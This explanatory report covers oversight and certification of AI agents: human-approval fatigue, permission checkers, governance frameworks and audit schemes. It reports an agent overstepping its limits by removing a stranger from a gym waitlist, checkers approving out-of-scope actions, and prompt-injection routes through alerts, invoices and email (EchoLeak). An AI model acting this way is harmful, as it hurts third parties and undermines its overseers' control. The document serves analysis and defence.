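The user in the gym case, whom the ABC calls Andrew, was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top, according to the ABC report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). Read literally, this was a question, and the agent answered it by testing the missing check on the person in first place. It removed that person from the list and told Andrew afterwards. When he told it to undo the removal, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

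Review after the fact quickly caught the removal because the agent reported it, but this did not help the stranger. Live monitoring would probably have failed too, since Andrew would have had to stop a single request to the booking system just before it went out. Approving a plan in advance would not have helped either. The agent discovered the flaw while working, so an honest plan would have been only to look for a way up the list.

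Approval of each action could have worked, but only if the request had said plainly that another customer would lose a place.

The most reliable protection would have been a firm limit, enforced by software outside the agent, that let it change only bookings in Andrew's own name. He could have set that rule without knowing about the flaw, because he only needed to know that his assistant had no reason to change other people's bookings. Few private users have a tool for this, though, and the gym's own software should have enforced the same rule for everybody.

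The next best protection is for the agent to ask for approval whenever an action affects someone else. In its note on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human review and approval particularly where an agent may deal with third-party services or other users. This works better here than Google's test of whether an action is irreversible, because almost anyone can tell that a stranger's place in a queue belongs to someone else, while the agent may not have known the action was irreversible until it was too late.

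### How carefully do people approve?

All of this assumes that a person who gets a clear request will read it. The largest direct test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

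An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It let through only six that the testers blocked.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that the checker would replace manual approval by default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. An engineer guarding a live database might do much better than 13.6%, but she would have to do several times better before approval became a reliable safeguard. Anthropic's interest also doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

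Field data are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence on their own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they give plans more thought, though some rejections may be about taste rather than safety. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

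In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The most common was access to the internet or other connected tools (36%), and 21% often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files this way. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. This is a problem because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

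Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited volunteers online and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and suspicious ones.

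Careless approval also appears in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval causes no damage.

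### Is automation bias to blame?

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found that people relied too heavily on machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

The evidence is more mixed for experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

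That gives some hope for a finance clerk who knows her suppliers. But high stakes alone don't seem to ensure close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

Diligent people can also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that sometimes left hidden defects in their work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, no matter how many defects they missed.

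Supervision works in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. Supervising took mental effort, and people noticed less of the rest of the page because they were following the agent's path. It is also easier to supervise an agent that visibly goes off course than one whose mistakes are harder to see, such as merging the wrong two firms on a list of 214.

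### One reviewer's hour

Even an attentive reviewer runs out of time. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and refers 5% of them to a person, who needs two minutes for each:

600 × 0.05 = 30 referrals, and 30 × 2 minutes = 60 minutes

Reviewing one agent's actions takes one reviewer the full hour, with no time for a break or a difficult case. To approve all 600 actions, the company would need 20 reviewers, or one reviewer who spent six seconds on each.

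In practice 5% is already too many, because referrals don't arrive at neat two-minute intervals. If they come at random moments and each takes exactly two minutes, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer gets to one:

| Share referred | Referrals an hour | Reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15 | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| 4% | 24 | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
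| 4.5% | 27 | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | 60 minutes | Keeps growing |

Reviewers speed up as their queue grows and start approving requests by reflex. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

The other 570 actions go ahead without human review. If one action in the hour is harmful and the agent picks its referrals at random, the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing it. With a good rule, the agent might refer nine in ten harmful actions, but a reviewer no more alert than Anthropic's testers would stop only about 12% of all harmful actions (0.9 × 0.136).

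### Referring fewer actions, by consequence

The usual response is to ask people to approve only the actions that matter. The agencies, AWS, Google and Singapore all recommend some version of this, which in Singapore's case means checkpoints for human approval. With fewer requests, reviewers have more time for each and may pay closer attention.

At present, the person using the agent often decides what matters. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. This is a good reason for companies to set the rules centrally, as the agencies recommend.

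A harder problem is that an action may not reveal its consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere. When the procurement agent raised the maximum price in a contract, the edit looked clerical, and the $9,200 order that followed was within its limits. A rule that checked each step separately could have allowed both.

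*Shall We Approve?* (2026) offers a partial answer for coding agents. The system runs a command, reports its observed effects to an AI approver, and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. This lets the approver judge a setup script whose name doesn't reveal what it does. The method works less well when a command plants something to run later, because the approver has to look for that separately. No system can take back an email once it has left the company.

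### Making actions reversible

If the company can undo an action, checking it afterwards is nearly as good as checking it beforehand. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task permits. For example, an agent could prepare payments overnight and leave them unsent until nine, when a clerk can review them together. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from an action, so that she can focus on the ones she can't undo.

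Delay can mean losing an opportunity, such as a supplier's discount that expires at midnight, before the clerk responds. Reversing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it in time. And an owner may be able to restore its own records but not what other people lost. If the gym put the stranger back in first place a week later, the class would already be over.

### Letting software do the checking

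Fatigue doesn't affect automated monitors, and Anthropic's checker performed as well after 50 requests as at the start. When Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

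*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine operations work, such as deleting old files. Of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Claude Code's checker approved 54%, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%.

This is consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers and checker there saw plainly dangerous commands, whereas deleting a colleague's old files looks exactly like deleting one's own. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered contained the rule that the action broke. A stronger model didn't reliably help, because it didn't have the rule either. The gym agent's removal of a stranger was the same sort of action, since it was an ordinary cancellation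 applied to somebody else's booking.

When the researchers added one sentence to each request, stating whose files the agent could touch and where, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions. The share of legitimate actions they wrongly blocked in the repeated test also fell, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. If a company sent every wrongly blocked action to a person, a rate of 10% would mean up to 60 referrals from 600 actions, twice what one reviewer can handle in an hour. At 2% or 3%, she would get 12 to 18.

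The agents also behaved better when the limits were stated. In 384 complete reruns, none proposed an action outside them. But the researchers took the sentences stating those limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they knew in advance which limits would matter. Andrew would have had to think of "touch only my own bookings" before he asked about the waiting list.

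## How would the frameworks treat the same agent, and what do they leave out?

The right limit is even harder to foresee when a company gives an agent control over its security settings, and the main frameworks disagree on whether the company should try to foresee it.

Suppose a software company hosts appointment records for several hundred clinics. Access policies in its cloud systems determine who can read or change what. An AI agent can rewrite those policies on the live systems, and a monitoring alert alone can trigger it. At 03:10 one Monday, the agent receives an alert that a clinic's account is downloading thousands of records, and it changes the policy to block the account.

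If a thief had the clinic's password, the agent has protected a lot of patients. But if the clinic was copying its records to a new system before the week began, its receptionists will arrive at eight and be unable to open the day's appointments.

### Six answers

The table applies six frameworks to this agent. "Silent" means the framework's text doesn't address the point. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) row combines its risk assessment, its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) and the Agentic Trust Framework, which is still under review.

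| Framework | Is the deployment acceptable? | Who must approve it? | What must the company record? | Whom must it tell outside? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS matrix (Nov 2025) | Yes, as Scope 4, with caution | Silent | The agent's actions, reasoning and behaviour around the clock | Silent | People and software; silent on outside reviewers |
| CSA (AICM 1.1, June 2026) | Yes, with every relevant control, firm limits and a kill switch | Technical and business owners and the security team, plus a risk committee at the top level | The risk ranks and the reasons for them; activity logs | Readers of its public registry, if the company submits an assessment | An independent auditor, at least once a year |
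| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | The company decides, within the law | Executives answer for AI risk; silent on who approves an agent | Intended uses, oversight arrangements, who decided to deploy and when | Affected communities, about incidents | The company, with independent assessors if it chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The company decides, after risk and impact assessments | Whoever the company makes responsible | Both assessments, the chosen controls and event logs | Users, about incidents | Internal auditors, plus a certification body if the company wants a certificate |
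| Singapore 1.5 (May 2026) | The company decides, after weighing the data, the agent's freedom and reversibility | Senior managers set permitted uses; people approve actions at checkpoints | The agent's identity and who stands behind it | Outside users of the agent | The company's product and security teams |
| Six agencies (May 2026) | No: low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | A person, before each high-impact action; silent on who approves the deployment | Every privilege change, and the agent's tool calls, reasoning and actions | Partners, about threats; silent on people affected | Outside reviewers of privileged systems |

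All six frameworks call for records, but of different things. An investigator needs both NIST's records, which would show who decided to deploy the agent and why, and the agencies' records, which would show which policy the agent changed at 03:10 and what it had read beforehand.

Only the CSA row names the people who must agree before the agent gets this much freedom. AWS News lists "governance processes for scope progression" among a company's next steps, but doesn't say who should run them. Under several of these frameworks, the engineer who built the agent could also approve it.

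### Should the company deploy it at all?

The frameworks disagree most in the first column. AWS and the CSA would let the company go ahead with heavy safeguards, although the CSA puts a very similar agent in its highest risk tier. NIST, ISO and Singapore leave the decision to the company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners rule the agent out because controlling access to patients' records is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive.

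The agencies also tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, but an agent that can rewrite any access policy can rewrite the one that governs it. This ability also weakens the main safeguard that AWS proposes, fixed controls outside the agent, because access policies are such controls and this agent's job is to change them. The company would have to keep the agent's own permissions and logs somewhere the agent can't reach.

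The alert gives an attacker another way to influence the agent. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the clinics' case, a thief could try to insert an instruction into the alert's text, for instance through a carefully chosen file name. Software can at least check whether a person who starts an agent has the right to do so, but it can't make that check when an alert starts the agent.

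The best argument for deploying the agent is speed. A thief who copies 1,000 records a minute will take 20,000 if the agent has to wait 20 minutes for the on-call engineer's approval. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions first, but their guidance doesn't address the harm this delay could cause when the action is a defence.

But the company could act quickly without an AI agent by using a fixed rule that suspends any account for half an hour once its downloads pass a set number. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, and hidden text can't change what it does. The agent could then gather evidence and draft a policy change for the engineer to approve. This arrangement follows the agencies' advice to consider other solutions, and AWS's later advice that a person should make the final decision about high-value live data. But it fits AWS's matrix badly, because an alert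 starts the work, as in Scope 4, while a person approves the change, as in Scope 2.

The company also has to decide what happens if the engineer doesn't answer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attack on approval systems that treat silence as consent. The attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday, and the system carries it out two hours later, before anyone reviews it on Monday. The paper recommends that unanswered requests fail. In this case, the draft policy should lapse, and people should decide beforehand whether the suspension lapses too.

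The agencies' answer is better for the agent as described. Their requirement looks too strict for a much narrower agent that could only briefly suspend one account, but a fixed rule could do most of that agent's job.

### What a crosswalk matches

Crosswalks are published tables that match the controls in one framework to those in another. They are meant to let a company that follows several frameworks reuse its evidence instead of repeating the work. Version 1.1 of the AICM comes with six of them, according to Virtualization Review, including one for the EU AI Act, one for the AIUC-1 certification scheme, and a single one for both NIST's framework and its generative AI supplement.

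By the CSA's figures, ISO/IEC 42001 only partly covers 97 of the AICM's 247 objectives, and NIST's two texts partly cover 119. A partial match could mean that two controls are nearly the same or merely that they concern the same subject, so the company still has to read both.

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, maps NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act to one another. Human oversight is one row of that mapping, and following it through for the access-policy agent shows how much a match can hide:

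| Text | Entry under human oversight | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 14 | If the law classes the agent as high-risk, people must be able to oversee this particular system |
| NIST AI RMF | Human-AI configuration; the Govern function | The company defines and documents who oversees the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Annex A oversight controls" | The company runs an oversight process that an auditor can examine |

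The company might write one page stating that the engineer on call can overrule the agent, and cite it in all three rows. That page would meet much of what NIST asks for. An ISO auditor would also want evidence that the company follows it. Neither the page nor that evidence would establish that the engineer can see a policy change in time to stop it. That ability matters most if Article 14 applies.

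Dhiman identifies three differences that crosswalks tend to obscure. The first is that only the Act is legally binding, and Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the law. The texts also cover different things. The Act regulates systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST addresses risk management, and ISO addresses the organisation. One ISO control may therefore correspond to several duties under the Act, and one duty to several controls.

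Finally, the Act and the CSA define risk differently. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by whether its intended purpose is on a list, which includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. That list may well not cover an agent that manages access to a software company's cloud, although the CSA would put the same agent in its top tier. Dhiman advises companies to record the verdicts separately and never average them.

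Much of the evidence can still serve more than one purpose. In Dhiman's example of a bank's credit-scoring system, the same model documentation, bias tests and decision logs support certification, internal governance and legal compliance. This is a sensible way to save work, though Dhiman hasn't yet tested the method in working companies.

Chaining crosswalks loses more detail. The agencies want a log of every privilege change. Someone could match that to ISO's control on event logs, and Dhiman's domain of transparency, documentation and records would then connect that control to NIST's "accountable and transparent" characteristic. After two plausible steps, a demand to log what happened at 03:10 has become a general aim, which the company could claim to meet with a good description of the agent.

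### Counting the gaps

Several studies try to measure how much the frameworks miss. The best-known figure is from *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025), which reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers reviewed three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They noted a concern wherever a recommendation could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They found 136 concerns and rated each for likelihood and severity. They agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

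However, the 69% described as "unaddressed" is the share of the researchers' own concerns that they rated high or extremely high, not the share of risks to AI systems that lack a safeguard. A framework with one serious fault and no others would score 100%, and adding a dozen trivial faults would improve its score. A framework with no content would give the researchers nothing to object to.

The published percentages also don't match the counts in the paper's detailed chapters:

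| Text | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share by those counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23%, or 56.41% in the discussion |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The paper's own counts for the three texts are almost equal, so they don't support the ranking. One summary table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. Four industry experts reviewed only a selection of the findings, weighted towards the most serious. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they may have overlooked some concerns.

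The individual findings are more useful than the percentages. In NIST's text, the most common fault was an under-defined process (32 of 78 concerns). Another group concerned controls that nobody could enforce as written, such as a call for "regular tracking" without a frequency or method. That criticism is fair and would also apply to the access-policy agent, although the study isn't about agents. The researchers also concede that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, but they object that organisations use them as if they were.

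In a response to the NIST request that AWS also answered, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's work on agents scored highest overall at 65.3%, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 48.7% and Google's framework 44.0%. Coverage across all 16 was weakest for non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. Five of the threats received no coverage from any framework.

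A generative AI model produced the first list of about 1,700 possible threats from an 86-chapter description of how such systems operate. One certified professional did the initial review. The researchers told the model to leave out risks that NIST's publications, including this framework, already dealt with. That makes sense in a search for new threats, but the list is a poor basis for grading NIST because it excludes much of what NIST covers.

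The percentages may also overstate every framework's coverage. Nguyen and colleagues scored each threat on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, OWASP's 65.3% is an average of 1.96, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. If the scores were rescaled so that such a framework got 0%, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%, NIST's 23% and Google's 16%. This reading would help explain why the paper's abstract states that no framework covers most of even one category, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with OWASP's 65.3% overall.

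Both studies are therefore better used as lists of questions to ask about a particular agent. Neither supports a claim like "NIST covers half of the risks".

Other papers make the same criticism without counting. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that the NIST and ISO texts don't settle where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence a company needs to replay a disputed action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) finds no unified model for governing an agent while it runs and gains autonomy. Both papers propose their own frameworks to fill the gap, so they have an incentive to find it. The criticism is right about NIST and ISO but less true of the agencies, which recommend a central decision point that checks every request as the agent makes it.

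### Agents with different owners

Suppose the clinic has its own agent, whose job is to keep the appointment system available. When the clinic's account stops working at 03:10, this agent switches to a backup account and resumes copying. The software company's agent detects the same pattern and blocks the backup account too. By morning the clinic has no working account, though each agent did what its owner wanted. Neither owner could have discovered the problem by testing its own agent alone.

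The agencies come closest to dealing with this. They recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, denying access to any agent outside it, and logging everything that agents send one another in a unified log. An organisation can do this for its own agents, but it can't add the clinic's internal records to its log. Singapore's advice on contracts might help more, because the company and the clinic could agree in advance that both agents stop and call a person when they conflict.

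*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists threats that OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems didn't cover, including attacks that exploit differences between agents and agents that gradually develop covert ways to coordinate. OWASP's later top ten for agents covers some related threats in its entries on insecure communication and cascading failures. But signed messages and automatic cut-offs work across two companies only if someone can get both companies to adopt them.

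It is also unclear who would pay for the clinic's lost morning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes the lack of liability frameworks for harm from coordination failures between agents. It also cites a legal comparison by Mökander and colleagues, who consider the spread of accountability across several agents to be the leading under-regulated risk.

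### People who are not customers

The clinic is the software company's customer, but a patient who misses an appointment because of the lockout has no contract with the company and may never have heard of it.

NIST comes closest to covering a person who is harmed by the agent but doesn't use it, because it calls for telling affected communities about incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 would give that person a way to report the harm, but they would have to know whom to complain to. Singapore's advice is about informing users, so it wouldn't apply to them.

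The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA asks organisations to coordinate with affected parties, but only over control incidents. The access-policy agent had instructions to shut out suspicious accounts, so the lockout was a mistake but probably not a control incident.

An automatic phone call would help the patient without any new framework. When the agent locks an account, the company could ring a number that the clinic registered beforehand. The clinic could then explain that the download was legitimate, or at least warn its patients before they set out. A phone call is safer than an email, because a thief who has the clinic's password may be reading its email too.

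### Agents inside AI laboratories

In a company that develops AI, a similar agent might control access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that train new models, and the software that monitors other agents. The AICM's model security controls mainly treat the model as something valuable that others may steal or tamper with.

An agent that runs on the laboratory's own model raises a different problem, because it could decide who gets access to that model and who can switch off the monitoring. None of the six frameworks has specific rules for this. Their general rules still apply, and the agencies' ban on agents changing their own privileges would rule out the worst arrangement. AWS wants companies to prevent agents from gaining capabilities without authorisation, but its matrix is for organisations that deploy agents, not those that build the underlying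 models.

The October guidance is for developers, but it focuses on incidents and on agents in training or evaluation. An agent that manages a laboratory's ordinary IT systems could easily fall outside a developer's plans for either. Developers' own policies also leave gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties deployment to a model's capabilities, is voluntary and doesn't specifically address the risks of agents working together.

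Outsiders can't easily tell how common such agents are. The AI Agent Index included only publicly available products, so an agent that a laboratory built for its own staff would not have qualified.

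## Who checks that an organisation follows a framework?

Outsiders can't easily inspect an agent that runs inside a company's own systems, so they rely on what the company tells them or on someone who has inspected it. If the vendor of the matching agent that merged the two paint firms tells the procurement company that it follows the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM), that claim could rest on anything from a salesman's impression to a week-long audit in which the auditors asked for logs.

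| Kind of assurance | What the vendor has to produce | Who examines it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished claim | Nothing, unless a customer insists | Each customer separately | Each customer, in staff time |
| Published self-assessment | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Anyone who cares to read them | The vendor, in staff time |
| Automated review | The same answers, in enough detail to pass | Software | The vendor, through a fee or a membership |
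| Audit by an outside firm | Policies, logs and other records, and staff to interview | The audit firm | The vendor |
| Accredited certificate | Similar evidence, again each year | A certification body that an accreditation body supervises | The vendor |

An outside audit adds the most assurance, because until then outsiders have seen only the vendor's own statements. Publishing those statements still makes them more credible, because customers, competitors and former employees can then contradict them, and a false statement can have legal consequences.

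An accredited certificate comes from a certification body that an accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, has assessed for competence and impartiality. Companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited bodies, so a customer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certification body's.

### STAR for AI

On 23 October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025) launched STAR for AI, a programme that covers most of these steps. The CSA publishes the results in the STAR Registry, a public database it already kept for cloud services.

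For Level 1, a company answers the AICM's questionnaire about one of its services and publishes the answers. The current version, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), came out on 23 June and has 320 questions. For each question, the company answers yes or no and documents how it implements the control, what evidence it has, and where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company may answer yes for a safeguard with minor gaps as long as it documents the gaps and gives a plan and a date for closing them. This encourages companies to disclose unfinished work, but customers who look only at the number of yes answers will overestimate how complete the safeguards are.

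The company can then submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that grades them with a language model. Members of the alliance get it free, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025). Copla's *CSA STAR*, a compliance vendor's guide, mentions a fee, presumably for everyone else. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a passing grade means that the answers met its benchmarks for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity". A well-written false answer might pass, because the software receives only the company's text.

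Level 2 involves an outside auditor, who does not necessarily check the questionnaire. When the alliance opened Level 2 on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire with a passing grade from the Valid-AI-ted software. The auditor examined the company's management system, but no outside person had to test whether the AICM's controls were in place.

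Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes now open to a company: ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management), both of them, or a SOC 2 report. Each route also requires a graded questionnaire. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the AICM's controls as "implemented and assessed" on the ISO/IEC 42001 route, but doesn't specify who assesses them.

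Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have had different things audited. One may have shown an auditor how it governs AI, while the other may have shown only how it protects information and covered AI in self-reported answers.

### Who is listed

Microsoft and Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, were the first two companies at Level 2. The security company Andesite announced that it was the third in the world. Its press release is dated 28 January 2025 but must be from 2026, because Level 2 didn't exist in January 2025. Theta Lake (2026), which makes compliance software, announced its Level 2 certification in May. Smaller firms have published Level 1 questionnaires, including a maker of software for freight forwarders (Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for celerity AI*) and an Australian software provider (Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI*).

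Some better-known companies have shorter entries. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* contains only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sierra sells AI agents that talk to businesses' customers, so a buyer would particularly want its answers about AI. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Sierra Technologies, Inc* contains only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire about cloud security.

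An earlier version of Sierra's entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI*, listed the certificate under "STAR Level 2", the older cloud programme's label. A hurried buyer could easily mistake it for STAR for AI Level 2.

### What a customer can learn from Microsoft's entry

Suppose the procurement company wants to build its next purchasing agent on Microsoft 365 and a manager looks the product up. In late November 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* contained four items that matter to her:

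| Item | Date | Whose judgement it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud security questionnaire | 5 October 2026 | Microsoft's |
| AI questionnaire, version 1.0.2, with a Valid-AI-ted badge | 18 November 2025, now "Deprecated" | Microsoft's, graded by software |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | None given | The alliance's, on the strength of the AI questionnaire and the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 24 October 2025 | An outside auditor's |

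"Deprecated" means that Microsoft had not updated its answers within their period of validity. They had lapsed only days earlier, and the alliance notes that a lapse doesn't necessarily indicate non-compliance and suggests asking the company for an update. But the Level 2 entry depends on those answers, and it was still listed with no warning of its own. Zendesk published its AI answers on the same day as Microsoft, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk*, so its answers were due for renewal at the same time.

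*Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), a post on the company's blog, reports that Microsoft publishes the questionnaires it submits. The manager can look in them for controls that Microsoft admits it lacks or expects its customers to provide.

She will learn much less about agents. Microsoft describes email, document storage, Teams, Office, Copilot and "other branded services" as one service, without mentioning agents, so a yes to a question about human approval could be true of one product and irrelevant to another. She wouldn't know whether her agent could email a supplier without asking, or how often it would follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

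Microsoft couldn't answer all of this in a public entry, because the customer's company decides what the agent can reach. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* likewise notes that the ISO certificate doesn't cover the state of any customer's content, permissions or agents.

### What the ISO certificate adds

The certificate has a narrower scope than the registry entry. Microsoft names two services that the certificate covers, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. A customer who relies on another AI feature in the suite can't assume that the auditor examined it.

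ISO management-system certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year in between. Copilot first received its certificate in March 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that an independent auditor has since recertified it, finding no non-conformities and suggesting no improvements. Collab365 calls the same check a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better. The difference matters to customers because a surveillance audit usually samples only part of the system.

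A clean audit is a good sign of how Microsoft manages its AI, but it is not evidence that Copilot resists attacks. In June 2025, three months after the first certificate, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract a company's data by sending an email, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

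The auditor may not have missed anything, since the certificate covers the management system rather than the product, and a prompt repair would count in Microsoft's favour.

### SOC 2 has no AI criteria of its own

Many American software companies offer a SOC 2 report instead of, or as well as, an ISO certificate. An accounting firm writes the report under the rules of the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The auditor compares the company's safeguards with criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is quite good at revealing rules that staff follow only when an auditor is due.

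None of those criteria is specifically about AI. A company can describe its AI safeguards and have the auditor test them, but other companies may choose different safeguards, which makes their reports hard to compare. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that risks specific to agents fall outside SOC 2's scope. A company could get a clean report on passwords, backups and staff access even if the auditor never asked what its purchasing agent is allowed to buy.

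In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint certification with the start-up behind AIUC-1, a set of requirements for agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA therefore appears to be borrowing criteria for agents rather than writing its own.

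### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

Of the three schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to checking the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Schellman, the first auditor AIUC authorised, explains how a company gets certified. AIUC helps the company fix any gaps, then tests the agent for invented answers, prompt injections, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. To test the procurement agent, AIUC might hide an instruction in a supplier's quote and see whether the agent obeys it. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and the audit is annual, so a new model shouldn't go untested for long. A second firm, the British certifier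 BSI, now audits operational controls for the scheme, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

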